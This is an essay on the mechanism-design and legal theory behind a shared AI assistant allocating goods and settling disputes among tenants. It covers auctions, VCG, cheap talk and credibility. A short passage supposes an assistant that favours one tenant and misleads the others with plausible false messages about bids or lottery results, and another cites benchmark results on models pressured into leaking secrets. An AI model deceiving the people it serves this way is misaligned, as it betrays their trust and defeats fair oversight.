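Theil takes the objection further, arguing that polycentricity is a problem for every way of making decisions. Legislatures and markets also affect people who had no say and produce results that nobody intended. His main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. The case was formally about a few named children, but the ruling made every state law that required such segregation unconstitutional. Under Fuller's test, the Court had probably gone beyond the limits of adjudication. But the alternatives had already failed, partly because segregated states kept Black citizens from voting.

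The legal scholar Neil Komesar centred his theory on this kind of comparison. In *Imperfect Alternatives*, he argued that most approaches to law concentrate on choosing the right goals and neglect the choice of institution, whether the market, the political process or the courts, all of which are imperfect. All twelve tenants might agree, for instance, that parking should go to whoever needs it most, and still have to choose who will judge the need. Shaffer (2013) explains that, under Komesar's approach, anyone who criticises one institution must also assess the flaws of the others.

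In the building, that means comparing an assistant that misreads some messages with a tenants' meeting that five people attend and an auction in which some bidders are much richer than others. A flaw in the assistant is a reason to defer only if the available procedure would do better. The presumption against ruling without authority remains, but given Komesar's comparison, an agent should not recommend a vote merely because votes work well in theory.

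### Different principles for different goods

Even when people conflict only because they want the same thing, there are many ways to share it. In *Local Justice* (1992), the political theorist Jon Elster studied how institutions such as draft boards and organ donation bodies allocate scarce goods and burdens. Depending on the good, they use waiting time, status, age, lotteries or other principles, and a principle that is right for one good may be wrong for another.

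Das applies Elster's framework to algorithms that allocate things society has decided not to sell, such as organs and shelter places. He focuses on three principles that depend on how well off each person is. If we treat welfare as a single number, w₀ is a person's welfare without the good and w₁ is her welfare with it.

| Principle | Who gets the good | Where institutions use it |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | The person with the lowest w₀ | Most US homelessness services |
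| Best final outcome | The person with the highest w₁ | Some selective public schools |
| Greatest improvement | The person with the highest w₁ − w₀ | Battlefield triage |

These principles can pick three different people. Suppose a parking space would raise the tenant who has trouble walking from 2 to 5, the night worker from 4 to 8, and a third tenant from 8 to 9. Need favours the first tenant, improvement favours the night worker, and the best final outcome favours the third. An algorithm can do this arithmetic if it has the numbers, but the arithmetic does not determine which principle to use.

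People sometimes accept a worse overall outcome for the sake of a principle. Das notes that transplant programmes commonly give priority to sicker patients, even though operating earlier on less sick patients might produce better results overall. Giving priority to the less sick would leave people feeling that society could abandon them.

He also warns that a series of locally fair decisions can add up to a serious disadvantage for one group. A tenant might narrowly lose the parking space, the locker and the best laundry hours, each under a reasonable rule. An assistant that handles all three decisions is well placed to notice this and tell the tenants.

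### Sorting the tenants' conflicts

The ceiling dispute is about a right and a fact. One tenant says her neighbour owes her money, and much depends on where the water came from. It is the least polycentric of the three, because the same two people have the main stake whichever way the decision goes and the possible payments differ only in amount.

The tenants need one decision about the courtyard that applies to everyone, and no standard determines what a courtyard is for. Facts such as the cost of paving are relevant but will not persuade someone who wants a garden. The decision also affects the parking dispute, which would end if the courtyard provided enough new spaces. The tenants would therefore do better to decide on the courtyard first, or at least make any parking allocation temporary.

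In the parking dispute, five tenants simply want a space. The night worker has a stronger reason, but it counts as a claim only if some rule recognises night work.

The tenant who has trouble walking is the borderline case. If the law or her lease entitles her to a space, the agent can test her claim against a standard and should treat it separately from the other requests. But if four tenants had equally good claims to the three spaces, the agent could use the standard to confirm that all four qualified, but not to decide which of them should go without a space.

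Mbazira's *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights* discusses a similar problem that South Africa's Constitutional Court faced in 1997. A man with incurable kidney failure claimed a constitutional right to dialysis at a public hospital, which reserved its limited treatment for patients who could recover. The Court reasoned that if he was entitled to dialysis, so was everyone in his position, at about 60,000 rand a year each, and it upheld the hospital's rule. The judges could test that rule against the constitution without deciding which individual patients should get dialysis. In the building, someone could likewise judge whether each of the four tenants qualifies for a space and leave the choice among them to a separate procedure.

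## Could the agent learn enough to decide well, and would it be believed?

Suppose four tenants qualify for a building's three parking spaces. The assistant could ask each tenant how badly they need a space and give the spaces to the three who need them most. Economic theory offers a strong argument that a central decider who asks people in this way can do as well as any auction or vote, but the argument depends on conditions that a shared assistant will rarely meet in full.

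### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, a trusted decider can achieve any equilibrium outcome of a mechanism by asking people for their private information and applying a fixed rule to their answers. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) describes a mechanism's planner as announcing, before anyone acts, which messages each person may send and how those messages will determine the outcome. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same.

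Suppose two tenants submit sealed bids in an auction for one space, and the winner pays her own bid. Each values the space at between $0 and $100 a month, with every amount equally likely, and knows only her own value. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. A tenant who values the space at $60 bids $30, which wins 60% of the time and leaves her $30 better off when it does, for an average gain of $18. Bidding $25 or $35 would reduce her average gain to $17.50.

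The proof puts an agent between the tenants and the auction.

1. The agent promises to halve whatever value a tenant reports and to enter the result as her bid.
2. It asks both tenants, in private, for their values.
3. If both answer truthfully, the agent enters exactly the bids they would have made themselves, so the same tenant wins at the same price.
4. The tenant who values the space at $60 could report $50 instead. The agent would then bid $25 for her. But she could have bid $25 in the original auction, where it was worse than $30, so she has no reason to lie.

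For any other mechanism, the agent can likewise ask people what they know, work out which messages they would have sent, and send those.

How reliably honesty is the best strategy depends on the mechanism the agent imitates. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) distinguishes strategy-proof rules from rules under which truth-telling is best only given what a person believes about the others. The sealed-bid example meets only the weaker standard. If the first tenant learned that her rival would pay no more than $20, she would do best to understate her value, because a bid just above $10 would certainly win.

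The principle also limits the agent, because asking people for information and applying a rule to their answers is itself a mechanism. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about how much they value an item, no mechanism can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens while keeping participation voluntary and needing no outside subsidy. If one tenant holds a space and another may want it more, this limit applies to the assistant, however capable it is, as long as it relies on what the tenants report.

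Communication must also be effortless, but sometimes it takes a great deal of work. For the two museums that shared the Timken paintings, a full report would have meant valuing each of more than a million possible collections. They could agree by bargaining without considering most of them.

Above all, the decider must commit to its rule before it hears anything. In step 4, the tenant tells the truth because she knows what the agent will do with her answer. The proof would fail if the agent might instead do whatever seemed best after seeing both answers. This makes the decider in the theorem unlike Fuller's judge, who hears arguments and weighs them.

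### Three tenants who all say ten

Suppose three tenants want one space, and the true strengths of their needs, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 9, 6 and 4. The assistant cannot see these numbers, so it asks for them and promises the space to whoever reports the highest. Exaggerating carries no penalty, and a tenant who admitted to a 4 would lose, so all three say 10. The assistant then has to pick at random, and on average it meets a need of (9 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 6.33, when it could have met a need of 9.

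Reading the claims more carefully won't help for long. If the assistant decided that an 8 sounded more sincere than a 10, the tenants would learn to say 8. Everyone who wants the space, including the tenant whose need is 4, has a reason to make whichever report gives the best chance of winning. A rule that keeps the tenants honest therefore can't let a tenant's report improve her own chances, which makes the reports useless for picking the winner. A lottery also achieves 6.33 and doesn't require the tenants to write letters.

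An auction can do better because a high bid commits the bidder to pay. If each point of need is worth $10 a month, the tenant whose need is 4 will not offer $90 for something worth $40 to them. The revelation principle implies that the assistant could get the same result by asking tenants for their values and charging the winner, but it would then be running an auction.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) defines cheap talk, a term from economics, as communication that is "costless and not directly verifiable". In the classic analysis, published in 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can carry some information when the speaker and listener want similar things, and that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

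For example, suppose a tenant needs between 0 and 10 hours a month in the laundry room, with every amount equally likely. The assistant wants to give her exactly what she needs, but she wants one hour more. She can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the assistant believed her she would always add an hour. In their model, the most she can convey is whether her need is below or above 3 hours. The assistant responds with the middle of the range, 1.5 hours or 6.5. A tenant who needs exactly 3 hours would like 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so no tenant gains by misreporting which range she is in. If she wanted at least 2.5 hours more than she needed, her messages would carry no information.

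Parking is a harder case than laundry time, since each tenant wants the space however small her need is.

People are more honest than this theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which people revealed more than the equilibrium predicts, even when they met only once. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that reputation and repeated dealings can also make messages credible. Neighbours deal with each other for years. But honesty helps only if the tenants are about equally honest. If the tenant whose need is 9 says 9 while the other two say 10, the assistant will choose between the two exaggerators and meet an average need of 5, which is worse than a lottery among all three.

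### Claims that someone can check

The assistant can decide better when tenants can prove what they say. A night worker can show a genuine rota that a day worker would not have, and a tenant who has trouble walking may have a medical certificate. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models this by limiting each participant to the claims that her actual circumstances allow.

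When people can prove what they claim, their silence can be informative too. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but may choose to say nothing. The seller with the best goods shows the proof. Buyers then assume that the others have something worse, so the next-best seller also has a reason to show proof, and so on. This reasoning works less well in an apartment building, because a tenant might rather lose a parking space than disclose a diagnosis, and the assistant couldn't tell her apart from a tenant with nothing to disclose.

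The case for asking is strongest in the ceiling dispute, because a plumber can look for the leak and each neighbour has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. In the parking dispute, rivals can challenge a forged rota, but no document shows that one tenant's need is a 9 and another's is a 6.

### Hayek, and an agent that reads everything

The assistant may not need to ask people what they need. It might be able to infer this from the years of messages, bookings and repair requests it already has.

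The best-known argument against relying on a central decider's knowledge is Hayek's case against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that the information needed to make the best use of resources exists only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in many people's heads. If one mind had all of it, finding the best use would be a question of pure logic. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

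People can learn what they need from prices without anyone collecting the rest of the information. If tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it costs more, not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek added that even a single mind with all the data would need to assign its resources numbers like prices, or it would have to work out the whole allocation again after every small change.

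A faster computer alone does not answer Hayek because, as *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out, he had shifted attention from solving a known problem to discovering and communicating the knowledge that defines it. AI may also help with discovering and communicating that knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning know-how that people could not previously write down into data that a central office can copy, and by letting the office process far more data at once.

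Their model compares a firm whose headquarters controls the assets with one whose local managers do. The number λ measures how much more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates everything, and α is the share of her productivity that a manager can achieve without headquarters. If the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, local control is better, as Hayek thought. If it can, and headquarters is able to process the information from K of its N managers, central control is better whenever

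λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With twelve managers and α = 0.5, coordination must multiply productivity by about 1.6 if headquarters can handle all twelve, and by about 3.2 if it can handle only six. AI favours the centre by raising K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give Mrs. Fields Cookies as an early example. In the 1980s, its headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

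In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. A café owner with a good AI system might no longer need a franchise head office's know-how in areas such as marketing and supply chains. Tenants with their own AI proxies could likewise find one another and arrange swaps without a central assistant.

The building's assistant weakens Hayek's point about circumstances. It might notice from messages and bookings that the night worker needs a space only during the day, when another tenant's car is always at her office, and suggest that the two share. Perhaps neither of them knew enough to think of it. The suggestion is valuable even if the assistant decides nothing, because the tenants can accept or refuse it.

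It helps much less with exaggeration. Old messages are informative partly because nobody wrote them to win a parking space. Once the tenants know that the assistant allocates spaces by reading their messages, some will start complaining about parking every week. Past actions that took money or effort are better evidence. A tenant who has rented a garage two streets away for a year probably wants a space, though a poorer tenant may want one just as much and have been unable to afford a garage.

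Preferences are also hard to infer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that predictive models work less well when people's tastes are unusual, and that machines may never learn preferences perfectly. Even if an agent could learn a tenant's tastes from a short chat, it would have to compare them with her neighbours' tastes, and it couldn't get a common scale for that from their messages.

Missing information can also spoil a decision even when the reasoning is faultless. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, simulated eight decisions by an AI system that receives a client's circumstances through a human manager and optimises correctly on whatever it receives. Leaving out the client's liabilities led to two choices that would have left the client short of cash, and passing on the wrong weights for the two parties'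 interests changed four otherwise acceptable choices. They warn that such a system may silently fill gaps with its own assumptions. An assistant that knows a great deal about one tenant and little about another may do the same.

### Would the tenants believe it?

Even if the assistant finds a good rule and everyone reports honestly, the tenants still have to trust it to follow the rule after it has seen their answers. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) asked when an auctioneer has a reason to keep a promise to follow the rules. Their auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, and each bidder learns only whether he has won and what he has to pay. The auctioneer can cheat safely if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation.

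For example, a bidder offers $100 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the auctioneer charges him $99. The winner cannot tell whether somebody else bid $99 or the next bid was only $60. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower.

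"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" calls a mechanism credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by cheating in ways that no single bidder could detect. It proves that no revenue-maximising auction can be credible, strategy-proof and limited to one sealed bid per person. Each of the standard formats has two of these three properties.

| Auction | One sealed bid each | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
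| Winner pays her own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first format, the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing other bids, because the winner's price depends only on her own bid. In the rising-price format, an auctioneer who invents a bid risks driving out the last real bidder. The proof assumes that only the winner pays and that the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. In *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) also constructed a credible, strategy-proof auction for several identical items, which would cover three parking spaces.

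The trilemma shows a weakness in the revelation principle, because a decider who collects everyone's information at once learns enough to cheat. Akbarpour and Li argue that revelation mechanisms "reveal too much", while a rising price limits what the auctioneer knows at each stage.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) showed that the first format stops being credible when the seller privately knows what the item is worth to her. In the paper's example, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller whose cost is 0 should set a minimum price of 1, and bidders who value the item at 2 will then bid 5/3. But once the first bidder has offered 5/3, the seller can tell the second that the minimum is 2, as a seller with the higher cost would. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller still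 has the offer of 5/3, so she averages 1.83 instead of 1.67. A landlord who could rent a parking space to an outsider at a price only he knows could do the same. Announcing the minimum price publicly prevents this, and the rising-price auction is credible even without an announcement.

Akbarpour and Li note that their auctioneer could be any mediator, such as a school-choice authority. But the trilemma assumes the mediator wants revenue, and the danger with a shared assistant is more likely to be favouritism. An assistant that favoured the night worker could tell the other tenants that someone had bid more, or that the price had risen past their limit. In a private lottery, it could tell them their names had not come up. These messages all have innocent explanations, so none of the three auction formats protects the tenants from an assistant that cares who wins.

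Publicity does protect them. An auctioneer cannot cheat if all the bidders announce their bids openly at the same moment. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén et al., 2026) proposes that an operator commit to its allocation rule over a public channel, so that participants can reconstruct the result and detect any departure from the rule. In the building, the assistant could post the rule and the list of entrants before a public draw.

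A private adjudication is harder for others to check, because the reasons may be confidential. *Trilemma* (2026), which tests agents that negotiate over assignments for different users, describes how an agent may know why its user objects to an assignment but not have permission to share the reason. If a tenant is ill, for example, the assistant must either betray her confidence or ask her neighbours to trust its judgment without an explanation.

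### How well do models adjudicate?

An honest model might still decide badly. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark with three tasks. In the first, the test with simulated colleagues, conflicting requests lowered nearly every model's accuracy.

In the second task, a model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, while some users have permission to see it and others try to persuade the model to reveal it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping secrets but only 60.4 for helping permitted users. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. An assistant that hears twelve people's private reasons would need to do well on both measures for months.

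The third task, scheduling a meeting, was the hardest. A model had to find out when each person was free and propose a time that suited everyone who had to attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Its success rate fell from 85.2% to 75% when participants disclosed only part of their availability at first. Some weaker models announced a time before they had asked everyone. Scheduling should be easier than allocating parking, since people have less reason to lie about when they are free.

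Yang and colleagues caution that all three tasks test compliance with an explicit policy. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well an assistant follows set rules than of how well it decides whose need is greater.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, come closer to that question. They asked models to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and compared the answers with those of people in earlier studies. The first set had 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Nine varied only one attribute and five involved trade-offs. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

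When two patients differed only in age or drinking habits, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people. They often disagreed about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. The differences were larger when considerations conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking habits, but many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, however sick she was and however much she drank, while people sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker in poor health. In a set of deliberately controversial cases, models gave more weight to life expectancy and less to waiting time.

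The models also varied much less in their answers. Across the 14 choices, people went against the majority 17.31% of the time, while the models did so between 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people on the grounds that when an institution consults the same model repeatedly, patients face that model's spread of answers. Consistency is normally a virtue in a judge, but a popular model's odd ranking could affect every building or hospital that uses it, whereas one person's affects only the cases she decides.

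In a further experiment, people and models could choose to flip a coin. People used this option across most of the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often of the models, though still much less than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. The experiment is close to a direct test of whether a model will leave a hard choice to a lottery when offered one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

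Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, which improved the models' predictions of those people's later choices by up to about 20 percentage points. The models also began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed over three quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped. A model like this cannot reliably tell which cases are too close to call. The tenants could instead agree in advance that the assistant must hold a draw whenever several of them meet the same published standard.

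## Sending the conflict to a market or auction

An auction discourages exaggeration, because a high bid commits the bidder to pay. Suppose no lease or law reserves any of the building's three spaces, and the tenants have agreed to let the assistant auction the spaces by the month. Seven tenants want one, and the most they would pay is $90, $70, $60, $50, $40, $30 and $20. The tenant who has trouble walking would pay $30, which is all she can afford.

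### Charging people for what they take from others

In a second-price auction for one locker, a bidder does best to bid what the locker is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. The same is true in an auction of three identical spaces if each of the three highest bidders pays the highest losing bid. If the tenants' four highest bids are $90, $70, $60 and $50, the top three bidders win and each pays $50.

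The tenant who values a space at $50 could win only by bidding more than $60, and she would then pay $60.

The economist William Vickrey analysed the second-price auction in 1961. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to almost any choice a group might make. Economists call the general version the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Everyone reports how much money each possible outcome is worth to her, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the largest total. Each person pays the amount by which her presence reduces the total value the others get. Without the $90 bidder, the other tenants would get spaces worth $70 + $60 + $50 = $180. With her, they get $70 + $60 = $130, so she pays $50.

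To see why honesty is best in general, let x be the chosen outcome and vᵢ(x) its value to person i. Her payment is the most the others could have had without her, minus what they have at x. What she gains overall is therefore

vᵢ(x) + (the others' total value at x) − (the most the others could have had without her).

She cannot influence the last term. The first two add up to the value of x for the whole group, so she wants the mechanism to pick the outcome with the largest total, which it does if she tells the truth.

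VCG can also handle spaces that differ. Suppose one space is covered, another is open, and three tenants value them like this.

| Tenant | Covered space | Open space |
|---|---|---|
| First | $80 | $50 |
| Second | $70 | $20 |
| Third | $30 | $25 |

The first tenant should get the open space, even though she values the covered one more than anyone else does. Giving the covered space to the second tenant brings the total value to $120, and no other arrangement exceeds $105. She pays $25 for the open space and comes out $25 ahead. For the covered space she would have paid $70, the amount her taking it would have cost the others, and come out only $10 ahead. This is a small polycentric problem, and the mechanism solves it without a hearing. It could also divide the Timken paintings if the two museums could value every possible collection.

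In principle, VCG could settle the courtyard dispute. If five tenants would each pay $100 for more parking and seven would each pay $60 to keep the garden, parking wins by $500 to $420, although the garden would win a vote. Each of the five pays $20, the amount by which the garden would have won without her bid. But the tenants may object to letting the building's character depend on who would pay most to change it, and Waldron's argument for voting supports that objection.

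### Who gets the $150?

The three winners of the parking auction pay a total of $150. If the landlord keeps the money, the winners are better off by 40 + 20 + 10 = $70. A free lottery among the seven tenants would hand out spaces with a combined value of $154 on average. The auction would give the spaces to the tenants willing to pay the most, but it would leave the tenants as a group worse off than the lottery would.

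Sharing the $150 equally among the twelve tenants, the obvious remedy, gives the fourth bidder a reason to lie about what a space is worth to her. If she bids $59 instead of $50, each winner pays $59, the total rises to $177, and her share rises from $12.50 to $14.75. She gains 25 cents for every dollar she adds to the price. But if she bids too high, she wins a space she does not want at that price, and someone who values it more goes without.

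The solution is to base each tenant's rebate only on the other tenants' bids. Under a rule the computer scientist Ruggiero Cavallo proposed in 2006, the assistant calculates what the auction would have raised without each tenant's bid and pays that tenant a twelfth of that amount.

- If any one of the four highest bidders had stayed out, the highest losing bid would have been $40 and the auction would have raised $120. Each of these four gets $10.
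- If any of the other eight had stayed out, the auction would still have raised $150. Each of these eight gets $12.50.

The fourth bidder now gets $10 whatever she bids, so she gains nothing by pushing up the price. The rebates come to $140. The remaining $10 has to go to someone outside the building, such as a charity, because tenants who expected to benefit from it would again want a higher price. After subtracting that $10, the tenants together get $210 of value from their parking, compared with $154 from the lottery. More simply, the landlord could keep the proceeds and cut everyone's rent by a fixed sum agreed in advance, though he would then bear the risk that a month's auction raises less than the rent cuts.

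### When someone already holds the space

If a lease gives one tenant a space that another tenant wants, the assistant can help them trade. This is harder than running an auction because the holder may also exaggerate what the space is worth to them, and because the limit on two-sided trade means some worthwhile trades will fail unless somebody subsidises them.

The second-price rule shows why the subsidy is needed. Suppose the space is worth $40 to the holder and $60 to the other tenant. To keep both honest, the rule charges the buyer $40, the lowest offer that would have succeeded, and pays the holder $60, the highest asking price that would have succeeded. Somebody else has to supply the missing $20, which is the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, calculated the smallest subsidy that would work when each side's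 value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It is 1/6, which equals the average gain from making every worthwhile trade.

Without a subsidy, the two tenants could each name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, both shade their prices. With values between $0 and $100, the holder asks for two thirds of her value plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of her own value plus $8.33. If the holder values the space at $40 and the buyer values it at $60, the holder asks for $51.67, the buyer offers $48.33, and they miss a trade worth $20. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the holder's by at least $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary, unsubsidised rule does better on average in this case. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, puts the average gain at 9/64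 out of a possible 1/6, so the best feasible rule yields about 84% of the possible gains.

Other patterns of values can be worse, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when the two values are independent, the best feasible rule always secures at least half of the possible gains. They also proved that no higher guarantee holds for every case. Earlier work had placed the best possible guarantee between 0.317 and 0.736.

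The theorem assumes that values can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then captures every gain from trade. Schottmüller adds that less information can help when people are unsure of their own values. If the buyer learns only whether her value is above a third of the maximum, and the seller learns only whether hers is below two thirds, a fixed price of one half captures 88.9% of the gains. Finer categories raise this to 97.5%. An assistant that appraises an unfamiliar storage room for both sides could apply this by giving each a rough estimate. This approach won't work for parking, because tenants already know how much they want to park.

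Schottmüller notes that Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that full efficiency is possible again when the parties start with more equal shares of the asset. The loss also shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Twelve tenants are a small market, so they would do better to auction the spaces for a few months at a time while everyone still owns them jointly. If they give the spaces away permanently and rely on neighbours to trade, some worthwhile trades won't happen.

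### The tenant who can offer only $30

A bid depends on how much someone wants a thing relative to how much she wants to keep her money. Suppose the tenant who has trouble walking rates her need for a space at 9 out of 10, but a dollar matters three times as much to her as to her richer neighbours. If they would pay $10 for each point of need, she would pay $3.33, so she bids $30. A neighbour whose need is 6 bids $60 and wins. The VCG mechanism has worked as designed, but the neediest tenant gets a $12.50 rebate instead of a space.

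How often this happens depends on the group. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective…?*, compared prices with crude rationing as ways of getting a good to the neediest people. Prices do better when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal, while rationing does better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal.

Both conditions show up when two tenants want one space, with a coin toss standing in for crude rationing. Suppose the poorer tenant's need is 9 and the richer tenant's is 5. The poorer one bids $30 and the richer one bids $50, so the auction meets a need of 5, while a coin toss would have met 7 on average. If the richer tenant's need were only 2, he would bid $20, and the poorer tenant, who needs the space more, would win despite the gap in income. If his need were still 5 but she were as well off as he is, she would also win, bidding $90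 against his $50.

*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) looks for the best possible rule for a market in which each person privately knows how much they value an item and how much an extra dollar means to them. The planner wants to maximise total welfare but cannot see who is poor. In this model, the free market is not always best, and the remedy depends on where the inequality lies.

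If one side of the market is generally poorer than the other, the planner should charge buyers more than it pays sellers and give the difference to the poorer side as a lump sum. If inequality is high within one side, price controls can be better, even though they force the planner to ration. A summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute explains how price controls can help poor sellers. People who are desperate for cash accept low prices, which drives the market price down just when an extra dollar would do them the most good. A minimum price prevents some worthwhile sales and lets some of the wrong people sell, but the money that reaches poor sellers can be worth more than both losses.

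The building could ration on the buyers' side in a similar way. Suppose it sells two spaces at a fixed $55 each and holds a draw for the right to buy the third for $15. The tenants who value a space at $90 and $70 pay $55 to be certain of getting one. The tenant who values one at $60 would gain only $5 that way, so she prefers a one-in-five chance of gaining $45. The other four also enter the draw, including the tenant who has trouble walking, who has only a one-in-five chance and may lose to someone who barely wants the space. A low price attracts both people with little money and people with little need, and the assistant can't tell them apart by their choices.

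It can separate them if tenants can prove need. Suppose the tenants agree to reserve one space for anyone with a medical certificate and auction the other two. The tenant who has trouble walking gets the reserved space, and the two highest bidders pay $60 each for the others. The total dollar value of the spaces falls from $220 to $190, which is a small loss if a dollar is worth three times as much to her as to the other tenants.

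Economists often reply that it is better to leave markets alone and help poor people with money. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) found that this holds under certain conditions on how people's tastes differ, provided that the planner can also set the income tax. An apartment building's assistant cannot tax anyone's income, so it can't assume that somebody else has already dealt with inequality. This matters less when little is at stake. *Price rationing* (2023), a post on the blog Interfluidity, observes that society loses little when only the rich can afford designer handbags but may lose a great deal when only the rich can afford food, water or housing. The post also points out that high prices are easier to justify when they increase supply, but a higher price for the building's three parking spaces is unlikely to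 produce a fourth.

### Giving everyone the same budget

If unequal wealth distorts the bids, the tenants could bid with something they all have in equal amounts. In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined castaways who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on their island. The auction has worked if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, a standard he called the envy test. Since everyone starts with the same number of clamshells, differences in what they end up with reflect their preferences rather than their wealth.

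Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose a version for AI proxies. Every user would start with the same amount of virtual currency, which her proxy would spend on shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a task queue. The proxy would need the user's permission, and large bids might also need her approval. Tomašev and colleagues caution that better proxies may still bid better, and that people who have no proxy, or don't want one, will need some other protection.

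Equal budgets do not make up for unequal needs. The tenant who has trouble walking would have to spend most of her tokens on parking, while her neighbours could spend theirs on the guest room. To address this problem, Dworkin suggested paying people with disabilities the amount of insurance cover that people would typically have bought if they had not known who would become disabled. Similarly, the tenants could agree to give her extra tokens.

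Tokens also fail when there is only one thing to bid for. Leftover tokens are worthless, so in a single auction for one space, all seven tenants would bid everything they had, and the assistant would have to draw lots. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues more generally that if users are alike, or all want the same resource most, markets with equal budgets merely split that resource equally, unless people can spread their spending over time.

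*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026) explains that tokens show which of several goods a person wants more, but not how strongly she wants any of them. A tenant who would be mildly pleased to have a parking space and one who is desperate for it may both put 80 of their 100 tokens on parking and 20 on the laundry. Making people wait or fill in forms does show how strongly they want something, since only someone who cares a lot will stand in line for three hours, but it wastes their time.

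Cai and colleagues showed that the better of these two simple tools captures at least 1/3.80, or about 26%, of the best achievable benefit after subtracting this waste. The result assumes that people's wants for different items are independent and that each extra item adds less than it would have added on its own. It is a worst-case guarantee, so typical results may be much better. But either tool can capture almost none of the benefit in the wrong circumstances. To choose the right one, the designer must know how wants are distributed, and a newly installed assistant will not know that.

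### Spending tokens over time

Repetition gives tokens value, because a tenant who spends them tonight has fewer for tomorrow. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) analyses one of the simplest systems of this kind. Everyone starts with a budget of credits. In each round the highest bidder gets the item, and the credits she bid disappear. Credits left at the end are worth nothing.

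Suppose the building has one guest parking space, which the assistant offers every evening, and seven tenants start with equal budgets. On any night the space is worth between $0 and $8 to each of them, with every amount equally likely. Under a rota, a tenant gets the space one night in seven whether or not she has a guest, so her average benefit is 57 cents a night. With credits, she can save up for the nights when she values the space most. Csóka proved that over a long enough run she can secure about $1 a night, even if the other six conspire against her, which is what she would get if all seven were like her and the space always went to whoever valued it most that night.

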